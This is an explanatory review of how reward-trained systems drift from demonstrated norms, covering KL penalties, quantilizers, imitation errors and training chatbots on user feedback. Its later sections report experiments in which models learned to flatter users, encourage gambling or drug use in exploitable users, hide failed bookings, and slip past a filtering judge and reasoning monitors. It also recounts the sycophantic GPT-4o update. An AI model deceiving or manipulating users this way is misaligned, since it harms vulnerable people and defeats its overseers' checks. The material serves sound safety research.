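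Dropping the penalty sometimes makes little difference to test scores. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), training raised the average accuracy of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on five sets of mathematics problems from 41.5 per cent to 53.4 with the penalty and to 54.0 without it. The paper takes the small gap as a sign that the model stayed close to its base even without the penalty. But two models can be equally accurate in mathematics and still behave very differently on other tasks.

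In other cases the penalty seems to matter. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) trained models to reason in the user's language. Removing the penalty and the periodic updates of the base policy together lowered scores substantially, but this test can't show how much each contributed.

Huang and colleagues trained a mathematics model with DAPO until its score on unseen competition problems peaked, then continued training from that point with different penalties, using the peak model as the base policy. Without a penalty, the score fell at once, although the model's training reward kept rising. With a penalty weight β between 0.001 and 0.1, the score fell later. With β at 1, it stayed flat.

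They give two reasons why the penalty falls short. First, it discourages unusual answers but does little to stop the model from abandoning familiar ones. If the base policy uses two methods equally often, a model that uses only one of them has a divergence of log 2, or about 0.69, however useful the other method was. Second, a strong penalty discourages good departures from the base policy as much as bad ones. Their remedy, which resembles a filled memory, includes a correct answer from the base policy in every batch of answers to a problem, so the model keeps practising methods that worked before. In their tests, this prevented the fall, and replacing the penalty with training on a mixture of the two policies raised the scores further.

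A penalty can also fail to have its intended effect. Computing it exactly would require a sum over every possible answer, so developers estimate it from a sample. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared two common estimates, each used in two places in the training program. Only one of the four combinations adjusts the model correctly on average. Another makes no adjustment on average, so the model drifts as if there were no penalty. In tests on mathematics, this combination made training unstable at several values of β, and a third made it collapse. The fourth, which popular training methods use, was stable but does not quite optimise the stated objective. The value of β in a company's documentation therefore doesn't show how closely its model stays to the base policy.

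The base policy may also change. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a penalty relative to a reference policy that changes during training. This lets a model improve steadily but also lets the influence of the original demonstrations fade. In the film example, suppose the designer keeps β at 1, trains the learner to the exact solution, makes the result the new base policy, and does this ten times in a row. The chance of the horror film rises in small steps from 1 per cent to 36 per cent, the same as with β at 0.1 and a fixed base.

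### Quantilizers

With a KL penalty, the size of the reward matters, so one wildly overestimated reward can overcome any β. A quantilizer uses only the order of the rewards. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how its researcher Jessica Taylor designed this method for systems whose reward leaves out some of what their operators care about. Her paper followed in 2016. A quantilizer works as follows:

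1. Take a base policy, such as the actions people would take and how often they would take them.
2. Rank the actions by estimated reward.
3. Keep the best fraction *q* of the base policy's choices, counting each action by its probability.
4. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to its base probability.

Discarding everything outside the best fraction *q* multiplies the probability of what remains by at most 1/*q*. Expected harm therefore also rises by a factor of at most 1/*q*, whatever the harm and however wrong the reward.

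Suppose one in 1,000 trips by human taxi drivers includes a manoeuvre that causes £10,000 of damage, so the expected damage is £10 a trip. The manoeuvre saves time and the reward omits the damage, so these trips rank near the top. A quantilizer that picks at random from the best 10 per cent of trips makes the manoeuvre at most once in 100 trips, so its expected damage is at most £100 a trip. One that picks from the best 1 per cent makes it at most once in ten trips, which raises the limit to £1,000. A learner that always took the highest-ranked trip could cause £10,000 of damage every time.

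The limit applies to each choice separately. If a harm takes three particular steps in a row, and the system quantilizes each step with *q* at 0.1, the harm can become 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Choosing among whole trips avoids this multiplication within a trip but requires many recorded trips, because the best 1 per cent of 1,000 trips is only ten.

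Carey tested quantilizers, which imitated the best-scoring fraction of human attempts, on three simulated tasks in which the reward differed from the real aim. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to travel but earned reward for leaning forward. In another, a pinball player earned points, but the designer objected to a trick that trapped the ball between two bumpers. Carey compared the quantilizers with learners that imitated all the attempts and learners that maximised the reward.

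The quantilizers did better than the reward maximisers, which exploited the faulty reward in all three tasks. But a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task. The quantilizers did slightly worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only task where the theory guaranteed a result. A trained network only approximates the best fraction of the demonstrations, so the guarantee may not hold in practice. For an absolute prohibition, these results give a designer little reason to prefer a quantilizer to plain imitation.

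### What the experiments count

Carey's tests are unusual because they measure whether the learner behaved as the designer intended, separately from the reward it received. Hester and colleagues report game scores, Uchendu and colleagues report task success, and most of the language-model experiments report correct answers. These measure how well or how fast a system learns, but they don't count violations of a norm that the reward omits.

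A good score can even be evidence of a violation. In the Atari game Road Runner, learners usually discover a way to score points that is very different from how people play. The best human demonstration scored 20,200. The learner trained with demonstrations beat that score and eventually matched the learner trained without them. Hester and colleagues count this as a success, which is right when the aim is a high score, but they don't report whether the learner used the same method. If it did, the demonstrations sped up its learning without keeping its behaviour human, and it would have violated a norm of playing as people do.

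*Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* comes closer to a norm, because reasoning in the user's language is a separate requirement from answering correctly. It also shows that such a requirement is hard to measure. Another model, M-Thinker, answered a Thai question in a mix of languages, including a lot of English and Chinese, yet an automatic detector rated the answer as almost 100 per cent Thai.

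To test whether demonstrations preserve a norm, an experimenter would need to leave the norm out of the reward and let the system earn more reward by breaking it. The experimenter would also need to count violations both while the system learns and long after it has surpassed its demonstrators.

### What nobody demonstrated

A learner that stays close to demonstrations also misses improvements that nobody demonstrated. In the Atari experiment, learners that only imitated did worse than the demonstrator in every game. Adding reward let the learner beat the best demonstration in 14 of the 42 games within 200 million steps.

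*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that under a KL penalty, an action with zero probability in the base policy stays at zero, whatever reward it would bring. Rare actions are also hard to find. If the base policy would show a new documentary once in a million evenings, the family will probably never see it, so the recommender won't get a rating that could make it more likely. Lowering β doesn't help until the first rating arrives.

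The base policy does not distinguish a film the parents rejected from one they had never heard of, since neither appears among their choices. Loosening the constraint makes both more likely. A designer can avoid this by changing the base policy instead of β. If the parents approve the documentary, the designer can add it to the demonstrations. The recommender can then learn whether the child likes it, while horror films remain as unlikely as before.

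## How a learner departs from its demonstrations

Designers add a KL penalty for departing from demonstrated behaviour, hoping that rare violations will stay rare. Suppose a taxi's base policy uses a forbidden bus lane 0.1 per cent of the time, because a few of the drivers it imitates did so. The bus lane earns 1 point more than the ordinary lane, and the penalty's weight, β, is 0.1. The best policy under this penalty multiplies the odds of using the bus lane by exp(1/0.1), or about 22,000, which raises them from 1:999 to about 22:1. The taxi then uses the bus lane about 96 per cent of the time.

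The new policy's KL divergence from the base policy is about 6.4 nats, the unit for KL divergence with natural logarithms. At β = 0.1, the penalty for this divergence is 0.64 points, while the bus lane adds 0.96 points on average, for a net gain of about 0.32 points.

An action's rarity in the demonstrations does little to stop the learner from adopting it, because the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the rarity. The penalty for making a one-in-a-thousand action certain is 6.9 nats, and for a one-in-a-million action it is 13.8. The drivers avoided the bus lane because it was forbidden, but the learner receives only the reward and the action's frequency, and a large enough reward outweighs a low frequency. To keep bus-lane use to 1 per cent, the designer would need a β of about 0.43, which would also more than quadruple the penalty on every useful change.

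If the base policy perfectly copied drivers who never used the bus lane, the learner would never use it either. But the base policy is usually only a prediction of what the drivers would do.

### Staying near a prediction of a person

KL divergence depends on the direction in which it is measured. Training the base policy makes the divergence from the driver to the prediction small, and the penalty keeps the divergence from the learner to the prediction small, but neither limits the divergence from the learner to the driver. Suppose the driver never uses the bus lane and the prediction gives that a 0.1 per cent probability. The divergence from the driver to the prediction is then only 0.001 nats. If the learner matches the prediction exactly, its divergence to the prediction is zero, but its divergence to the driver is infinite because it sometimes uses the bus lane and the driver never does.

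Cohen and colleagues argue that a careful predictor has to leave some probability on such actions, especially in new situations. If the recordings contain no flooded streets, they can't rule out that the driver would use the bus lane in a flood. The argument makes these assumptions:

- The predictor considers every computable hypothesis about the demonstrator and gives more initial weight to those with shorter programs. This ideal is called Solomonoff induction, and no computer can carry it out exactly.
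- The learner acts over one long period without restarts, and the designer limits the total KL divergence over that period.
- The reward is imperfect, so a policy that earns nearly the maximum is unacceptably risky.
- Something happens that has never happened before.

The theorem is that, after the new event, some policy earns arbitrarily close to the maximum expected reward while staying within a limited KL divergence of the prediction. The limit depends on the length of the shortest program that describes the reward, the event, and a number that combines the target reward with the probability of the history so far. It does not depend on how safe the demonstrator was or on how long the policy then runs.

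The proof pairs each hypothesis about the demonstrator with a modified one. For example, the hypothesis that the driver always keeps out of bus lanes is paired with the hypothesis that the driver does so until the first flood and then does whatever earns the most reward. Both predict the same behaviour before the flood, so earlier recordings can't distinguish them. The added clause reduces a hypothesis's weight only by making its program longer. If it adds 20 bits, the modified hypotheses keep at least about a millionth of the total weight, and the learner can raise that share to near certainty using about 14 nats.

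More recordings help very little. As recordings accumulate, the simplest events stop being new, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous data sets.

The theorem shows that a bad policy exists within the limit, but not that training would find it. Nobody knows how long the relevant descriptions would be for a real system. However, changing the measure of distance does not easily solve the problem. Total variation distance adds up the changes in probability regardless of how rare each action was. With a limit on that distance, the learner raises the probability only of reward-maximising actions, even if the base policy copies the trusted person perfectly.

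### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a language model, Mixtral-8x7B. The learner played a teacher, with the untrained model as its base policy, and a copy of the model played a student. After each student reply, the teacher received a reward between 0 and 1, based on how positive a separate program judged the reply to be. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (words or parts of words), and the teacher had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

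The teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and keeping turns empty left room for many more of them. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more turns. A budget of 10 nats was too small to change the spacing or guarantee empty replies, but the teacher used almost all of it to move toward silence.

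Most of the divergence from the base model came at the start. Once the transcript contained a few empty turns, the base model predicted more of them, so continuing added little divergence. In longer conversations with the same limit on total divergence, the share of empty turns stayed about the same when the limit was 10 nats and rose when it was 20. Average divergence per token would therefore be misleading, because it falls as the conversation gets longer even if the behaviour gets no better.

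The language model GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and judged the base model better than the 10-nat teacher in 85 per cent of pairs and better than the 20-nat teacher in 89 per cent. With a budget of 10 nats, a teacher can always do something that the base model would do in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence.

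The experiment supports the claim that a learner can amplify simple behaviour that the prediction fails to rule out while departing only slightly from that prediction. It does not test whether reward-maximising behaviour is usually simple, which the theorem also assumes. The evidence is also thin, with three training runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because the teacher had not learned to earn much reward.

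### Rewards with occasional huge errors

In the bus lane example, the reward was wrong by a modest amount. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examine rewards that are occasionally wrong by an enormous amount. They treat the reward as the true value of an action plus an error, and ask how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. The error has a light tail if this decline is at least exponential, and a heavy tail if it is slower, which makes extreme errors more likely.

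Suppose the chance of an error above *t* is 1/*t*³, which is a heavy tail, or exp(−*t*), which is a light one. A learner could seek out such errors just often enough to raise its average reward by at least 10 points:

| Size of error | How often the learner seeks it | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 | 1 time in 100 | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| Over 100,000 | 1 time in 10,000 | 0.0024 nats | 10.0 nats |

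When the errors have a heavy tail, the learner can get the same gain with almost no divergence by exploiting larger errors less often. Kwa and colleagues prove that the average reward can then grow without limit while the divergence approaches zero and the average true value approaches a level no higher than the base policy's. A user would see a system that behaves almost exactly as before, except for very rare actions with extremely high rewards.

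If the errors have light tails and are independent of the true value, relaxing the penalty eventually produces actions of high true value. But independence is a strong condition: if large errors occur only among mediocre answers, selecting the highest rewards will pick mediocre answers with large errors, even when the tail is light.

Kwa and colleagues then tested two reward models, programs that predict how people would rate an answer, on 30,000 random strings of tokens and 16,000 strings written by a language model. Most results fitted a light tail, although one test on random strings was ambiguous. They also searched for strings with exceptionally high rewards. Producing the highest-scoring string 1 per cent of the time would have taken 13 nats and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. They could not search every string, and they tested only one small and one medium-sized model,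 but they found no sign that this failure affects such models.

A reward with a fixed range, such as a star rating, can't have a heavy tail. Minutes watched or money spent might have one, but capping them would make the learner ignore real large gains and losses. The other failures can also happen with a fixed range. The silent teacher's reward never exceeded 1, and the bus lane was worth only 1 extra point.

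### Small errors that lead to unfamiliar situations

In the cases so far, reward drew the learner away from its base policy, but imitation can also fail without any reward. Suppose a self-driving taxi learns from recordings of drivers who always keep to the middle of the lane. It then drifts slightly to the left, where no driver ever was. The recordings don't show how to steer back from there, so its next action is more likely to be wrong and to take it further left.

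Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed how such errors add up. According to the review in Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, an imitator with error rate ε in the situations the demonstrator meets can make as many as *T*²ε mistakes on average in a task of *T* steps. A taxi that errs once in 1,000 steps and always recovers at once makes an average of 0.1 mistakes on a trip of 100 steps. If it never recovers from its first mistake, it averages about 4.9, and about 19 on a trip twice as long.

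The errors can grow much faster when actions vary continuously, as in steering. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that they can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in control systems that seem easy. A one-millimetre deviation that doubled at every step would exceed a metre after ten steps. In the paper's experiments, errors compounded significantly under plain imitation. A diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually refining random noise, did better. Action chunking, in which the system commits to several actions at a time, improved the results further.

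Errors grow more slowly, at most polynomially with the length of the task, when the system chooses from a fixed list, as a film recommender or a language model does. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites a 2024 result by Foster and co-authors that changing the quantity minimised in training can remove the harmful effect of length altogether in such settings. That remedy is not feasible for continuous control.

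A KL penalty doesn't solve this problem, because it compares the learner with the base policy in whatever situation the learner has reached. If the taxi is at the kerb, the penalty keeps it close to what the base policy would do there, even though no demonstration covered that situation.

### Copying the wrong cue

An imitator can also learn to predict the demonstrator's actions from the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car that learns from pictures of the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. The imitator can predict braking very well from the light, without using the pedestrian in front of the car. When the imitator drives, the light stays off until the imitator brakes, so the light gives it no cue to start braking.

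Here the norm may be clear to anyone watching, but the system has tied it to something that only happened to occur alongside it. The gardener's detours, by contrast, were ambiguous because several norms fitted the same walks.

The misleading cue is often the system's own last action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. In recordings, a car waiting at a red light is nearly always still waiting a moment later, so the driver's last action predicts the next one well. A car that learns to repeat its last action may not move when the light turns green. The cue can also be an object. In an example from *CIVIL* (2025), a robot that should attend to a cup infers the cup's position from a nearby bowl, and gets the position wrong when somebody moves the bowl.

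Ordinary tests on held-back recordings don't catch the mistake, because the cue is still present in them. de Haan and colleagues reproduce results from an earlier study of driving in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Two otherwise identical imitators learned from overhead images, one with a record of the car's past positions and one without:

| Measure | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
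| Error in predicting held-back demonstrations (perplexity) | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The imitator with more information predicted the demonstrations better but drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions. The counts of interventions and collisions varied a lot between runs, but it did worse on every measure of actual driving.

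De Haan and colleagues propose training one network that can act on any subset of the available cues. To find the right subset, the system can ask an expert about situations in which the subsets lead to different actions, or it can try the subsets and keep the one that earns the most reward. In their tests, this approach needed far fewer questions than earlier methods that ask an expert. Only asking the expert is suitable for a norm that the reward leaves out, because a system that chose by reward might well keep a subset that ignores the pedestrian if braking for people made trips slower.

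### Asking the demonstrator when uncertain

Several of these failures begin when the system acts on a guess, so one reply is to have it ask instead. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed an imitator that does this while it is in use:

1. Keep a set of hypotheses about the demonstrator, and weight each by how well it has predicted the demonstrator's actions.
2. Take the hypotheses with enough weight to be serious candidates.
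3. Give each action the lowest probability that any of these candidates gives it.
4. Pick an action with those probabilities, and use whatever probability is left over to ask the demonstrator to act.

Suppose three candidate models of a taxi driver predict a 30, 20 and 0 per cent chance that the driver will use the bus lane in a flood, and otherwise the driver stays in the ordinary lane. On its own initiative, the taxi chooses each lane with the lowest probability that any model gives it, so it never uses the bus lane and uses the ordinary lane 70 per cent of the time. It asks the driver the remaining 30 per cent of the time.

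The researchers tried the method on an invented travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation specifies four features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, and a client leaves if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator considered about half a million hypotheses. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it consulted the agent an average of 487 times per run, and no client left. Clients made requests in about three steps out of eight, so the imitator consulted the agent on roughly 4 per cent of requests.

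The method guarantees that the probability of asking shrinks toward zero and that events very unlikely under the demonstrator stay unlikely under the imitator. These guarantees hold without restarts, which suits an online learner, but the bounds are extremely loose. The theorem limits the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking. For the travel agent, if all the hypotheses start with equal weight, that limit is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, although the sum cannot exceed 32,768 in a run of that length. The small number of questions is therefore an experimental result that does not follow from the theorem. The guarantees also require one of the hypotheses to describe the demonstrator correctly, which is rarely the case with real people.

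Cohen and colleagues propose this cautious imitator as the base policy for a learner that seeks reward. If the true description is among the candidates, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would. A learner within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of the demonstrator, and it never takes an action that the demonstrator would never take. This closes the gap in the original argument, at least in theory.

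The method needs a demonstrator who stays available indefinitely, though the system asks for help less and less often. If the demonstrator were a parent, most of the questions would come when something new came up, whether or not the parent was free to answer, and without an answer the system would have to do nothing. Nobody yet knows how to run the method at the scale of a language model. A possible approximation is to train several models and ask the demonstrator when they disagree, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse it where the outcome could be catastrophic, because all the models might share a blind spot.

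### Correcting the learner in the situations it reaches

A taxi that has drifted toward the kerb needs examples of steering back, which a demonstrator can supply after seeing it drift. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced DAgger, the best-known method of this kind. The imitator acts, the demonstrator supplies the correct action for each situation the imitator reached, and the imitator trains on all the examples collected so far. These steps repeat until the examples cover the situations that the imitator's own actions lead to.

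When mistakes are recoverable, this kind of training can reduce the worst case from *T*²ε mistakes to about *T*ε, or from several mistakes to about 0.1 on the 100-step taxi trip. In tests, DAgger outperformed earlier approaches on the racing game Super Tux Kart, where a human expert supplied the correct steering, and on Super Mario Bros., where a planning program supplied the moves. The corrections can also expose a mistaken cue, because the expert will label "brake" in situations where the dashboard light is off.

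However, the imitator has to make its mistakes before anybody can correct them. This is harmless in a game that restarts, but de Haan and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to put a human driver into the dangerous situations a half-trained car would reach. The formal guarantees also assume restarts. The corrections are best collected on trial lists or in a simulator, as are a teacher's labels on a learner's own choices.

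*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that when small deviations naturally grow, no method that learns only from fixed recordings can prevent exponential errors. But it also proves that plain imitation is enough if the expert's recordings are sufficiently varied. A demonstrator could provide that variety by deliberately leaving the middle of the lane and steering back, though this would mean driving less well while recording.

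### Measuring distance over the situations visited

The usual KL penalty adds up differences between single actions, but small differences in actions can lead to very different outcomes. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan show this in *Correlated Proxies* (2024) with a simulated insulin pump whose reward overweights the cost of insulin. A learner that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the base policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

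They instead penalise differences in how often each policy visits each combination of situation and action. They also replace KL divergence with χ² divergence, which rises much faster when an action becomes many times more common than before. In the bus lane example, with a penalty of 0.1 times the square root of the χ² divergence, the taxi would lose about 3 points for using the lane 96 per cent of the time, compared with 0.64 points under the KL penalty. The taxi would do best to leave its behaviour unchanged. With a multiplier below about 0.03, it would switch to the bus lane completely.

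Laidlaw and colleagues trained learners on faulty rewards in simulated tasks and scored them on the true aim. The table gives median scores over five runs, and higher is better:

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | Single actions, KL | Situations and actions, χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
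| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, every learner did far worse than the base policy. In the insulin task, the usual penalty prevented this but did not improve on the base policy, while the new penalty produced about 86 per cent of the improvement gained by training on the true aim. In the pandemic task, the new penalty produced only about 11 per cent. For a language model that gives a single answer, the two ways of measuring distance are equivalent, so the choice between them matters mainly for systems that act over many steps.

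The guarantee behind the method requires the reward to correlate positively with the true aim across the base policy's behaviour. That is plausible for a taxi's driving as a whole, but it fails if the only choice is between the two lanes, because the violation always earns the higher reward. The reported scores also use the best penalty strength for each method, selected by measuring performance on the true aim. A designer whose reward omits a norm lacks that measurement and so cannot select the strength this way.

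The new distance is also harder to compute because it requires a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell the learner's behaviour from the base policy's. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) found that the original program trained this network too little. As a result, learners still reached situations that the base policy never visited, where the penalty should have been prohibitive. Training the discriminator for longer greatly reduced these visits but took more computing time.

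Liu and colleagues also changed the objective, so that their learner optimises for the worst true aim that would still have a given correlation with the reward. Across five tasks, it had better worst-case scores than the earlier method and similar scores on the actual aim. The better worst-case scores are less surprising than they sound, since the method optimises for them. The scores also leave out runs that entered situations unknown to the base policy. A version that assumed the true aim was a weighted sum of known features lost much of its advantage when the list of features was incomplete, as it would be if it left out the norm.

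In the pandemic and insulin tasks, the discriminator flagged no visits to unknown situations. Liu and colleagues caution that it may have failed to detect them.

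## When user feedback rewards breaking the norm

A film recommender that freezes its norm estimate at release can keep learning from ratings without losing the norm. A language model usually has no separate norm estimate. Developers first train it to refuse harmful requests, and if they later train it on its users' reactions, they change the same weights. When users reward replies that break the norm, this later training can undo the refusal training. Developers try to prevent this by mixing safety examples into the new training, filtering out harmful conversations, or stating the norm in the model's instructions.

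Companies want user feedback because it is free to collect and measures what customers like. Paid annotators, the usual source of ratings, also make mistakes that a model can exploit. But *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model generally has no information about the annotator who will grade it. It may have a lot of information about a user, from the conversation or from stored notes, so its replies can adapt to that person's weaknesses.

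### Training on simulated thumbs up and down

Williams and colleagues imitated a company that releases a chatbot, collects ratings and retrains it. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training, and repeated four steps:

1. Let the current model hold conversations with simulated users.
2. Have another language model play the user and rate each reply from 1 to 10.
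3. Label the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations "thumbs up" and the worst-rated sixteenth "thumbs down".
4. Train the model to make the first group of replies more likely and the second less likely.

They ran this in four settings, with nearly 130,000 different opening situations. In each setting, they designed the users so that a violation could earn a better rating than good behaviour:

| Setting | What the users rewarded | What the model learned |
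|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Approval of a harmful habit, such as gambling or drinking | To encourage the habit |
| Booking tickets | No mention of an error, although the booking tool always failed | To claim success, carry on as if nothing had happened, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice on a risky activity | The conversation as a whole, more highly if they had tried the activity and enjoyed it | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users tried it |
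| Politics | Agreement with their opinions | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original model almost always behaved acceptably, except in some of its advice on risky activities. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme in later ones. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit wondered about selling the pharmacy's medicine to pay for tickets. The trained model praised the plan and explained how to keep colleagues from noticing.

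The training found such replies only through random variation in the model's answers, and it reinforced whatever the users preferred. An earlier version of the experiment, which trained only on the best-rated conversations, gave similar results, but the model learned more slowly and less reliably.

### When two users in a hundred are exploitable

Most people who talk to a therapy chatbot about gambling would probably not reward it for telling them to gamble more. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into exploitable users, who rewarded the chatbot for encouraging their habit, and others, who did not. The model received notes on each user that described exploitable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

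Even when only 2 per cent of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in those users while treating the rest properly. An invented set of ratings shows why. Suppose ordinary users give frank advice 8 and encouragement 3, while exploitable users give frank advice 5 and encouragement 9. If 2 per cent are exploitable, the average ratings are:

| Policy | Average rating |
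|---|---|
| Frank with everyone | 7.94 |
| Encouraging with everyone | 3.12 |
| Encouraging only with exploitable users | 8.02 |

Encouraging the other 98 per cent of users would lower the average, so their feedback protects them. It doesn't protect the exploitable users, because the model can treat the two groups differently. The average rises by 0.08, which a company monitoring it would see as a slight improvement.

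To get the extra reward, the model must be able to tell the groups apart. With these ratings, encouragement has the higher expected reward when the chance that a user is exploitable exceeds 5/9, or about 56 per cent. If 2 per cent of users are exploitable, a cue has to be about 61 times as common among them as among other users to raise the chance to that level. Several weaker cues together can have the same effect.

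Williams and colleagues found that the model could use almost any cue to identify exploitable users. In a further test, half the users were exploitable, and the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for exploitable users and blue for the others. The model learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than with the notes about gullibility. The researchers suggest that calling a user gullible may at first make a safety-trained model more careful.

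In another test, the two groups started with identical descriptions and messages, so the model could distinguish them only by how they responded. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with exploitable users and 20 per cent of those with others. The model can therefore target exploitable users without stored notes, but without good cues it also harms people who never rewarded the behaviour.

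A small percentage of exploitable conversations may be enough for a system to learn from, because a popular service has so many users. The online post *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* argues that the number of exploitable conversations matters more than their share. For example, if one in 1,000 of a service's 10 million rated conversations were exploitable, the system would have 10,000 to learn from.

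### Safety examples in the training mix

Williams and colleagues first tried to preserve the norm by adding examples from two public collections of good and bad answers, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, to every round of training. This reduced the harm slightly in some settings but did not prevent it, even when such examples made up 75 per cent of the training data.

The mixture resembles the filled memory of demonstrations and has the same gap. A good answer to a stranger's question about drugs gives the model little guidance on how to answer a user whose notes describe him as dependent on the chatbot. The model can therefore learn to behave well on ordinary questions and badly with exploitable users.

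Williams and colleagues ran public tests of toxic language and of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Feedback training often had little effect on the scores, and the model trained with 2 per cent exploitable users scored no worse than before training. Adding safety examples improved the therapy model's scores, although the model still encouraged harmful habits. A developer who relied on the scores would have concluded that the safety examples had worked.

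### A judge that filters the conversations

In the second attempt, another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations selected for training and removed those in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully. Williams and colleagues tried giving this filter a general instruction to look for harm, a written set of principles, and a five-point scale of harm with a strict cut-off. They also tried using the removed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version worked best in every case, and the benefits of the strict scale and the negative examples did not add up when the two were combined.

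The filter failed for different reasons in different settings. In therapy and politics, it removed most harmful replies, but the model still learned to produce them. According to the researchers' online post, the filter eventually rejected almost 100 per cent of therapy conversations. The remaining conversations were mild, but users gave higher ratings to the slightly more encouraging ones.

Suppose a filter removes harmful replies to a gambler but keeps both "It would be wise to stop" and "I can see why you enjoy it". If users rate the second higher, training makes replies sympathetic to gambling more likely, including ones far more sympathetic than any the filter kept. Removing every harmful example is therefore not enough. The developer would also have to make sure that ratings of the harmless replies did not consistently favour those closer to harm.

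With ticket bookings, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming that it had made the booking. Instead, the model learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This is close to norm avoidance, since a user who no longer wants a ticket doesn't need to hear that the booking failed. The judge missed it, even though it had access to the failed tool calls and its instructions defined hiding an error from the user as deception.

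The replacement is harder to detect than the original violation. A traveller given a false confirmation will discover at the airport, if not sooner, that they have no ticket, but one who stayed at home because of the weather may never suspect anything.

The same judge could also filter replies after release. It would have blocked most harmful replies in therapy and politics, but let through many of the subtler ones about bookings and risky activities.

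Reading the model's reasoning may not reveal the problem either. Williams and colleagues asked a trained therapy model to write out its reasons before replying, and it nearly always justified encouraging a harmful habit as being good for the user. In one test, the opening text stated that thousands of doctors were certain a drug would kill the user, and the model concluded in its written reasoning that the doctors were wrong. These written reasons may not reflect how the model arrives at its answer, and the researchers used an extreme prompt to get detailed ones. Still, a monitor that searched only for stated bad intentions would have missed most of these cases.

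### How far the simulations carry over

Violations earned unusually high rewards in the simulations. Real booking tools sometimes work, and real users would not reliably think better of a chatbot after smoking a first cigarette. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this and aim to show that the behaviour can emerge, without estimating how often it would. They did not experiment on real users, partly because encouraging people's addictions would be unethical. They cite a study from the same year by Jiaxin Wen and co-authors in which training on human ratings made models better at misleading real annotators about whether answers were correct.

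The models were also small. The same pattern appeared in three versions of Google's Gemma-2, the largest with 27 billion parameters, but the results can't show how a much stronger model would respond to the same training. It might find better ways to earn ratings, or it might recognise the harm more reliably. In the main tests, the models were trained on conversations of only one or two turns, because training on up to ten turns was unstable.

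*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments on public policy, finance and health with participants in the United States, Britain and India. It measures how often a model uses manipulative techniques separately from whether participants change their beliefs or behaviour. Running such a test before and after feedback training would show whether the training had made a model more manipulative with real people, or only more persuasive to a simulated user.

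### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case with real users involved ChatGPT, which 500 million people then used each week. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind the service. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update violated OpenAI's own published principles for its models, the Model Spec, which discourage sycophancy.

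OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gave more detail. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs up and down, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

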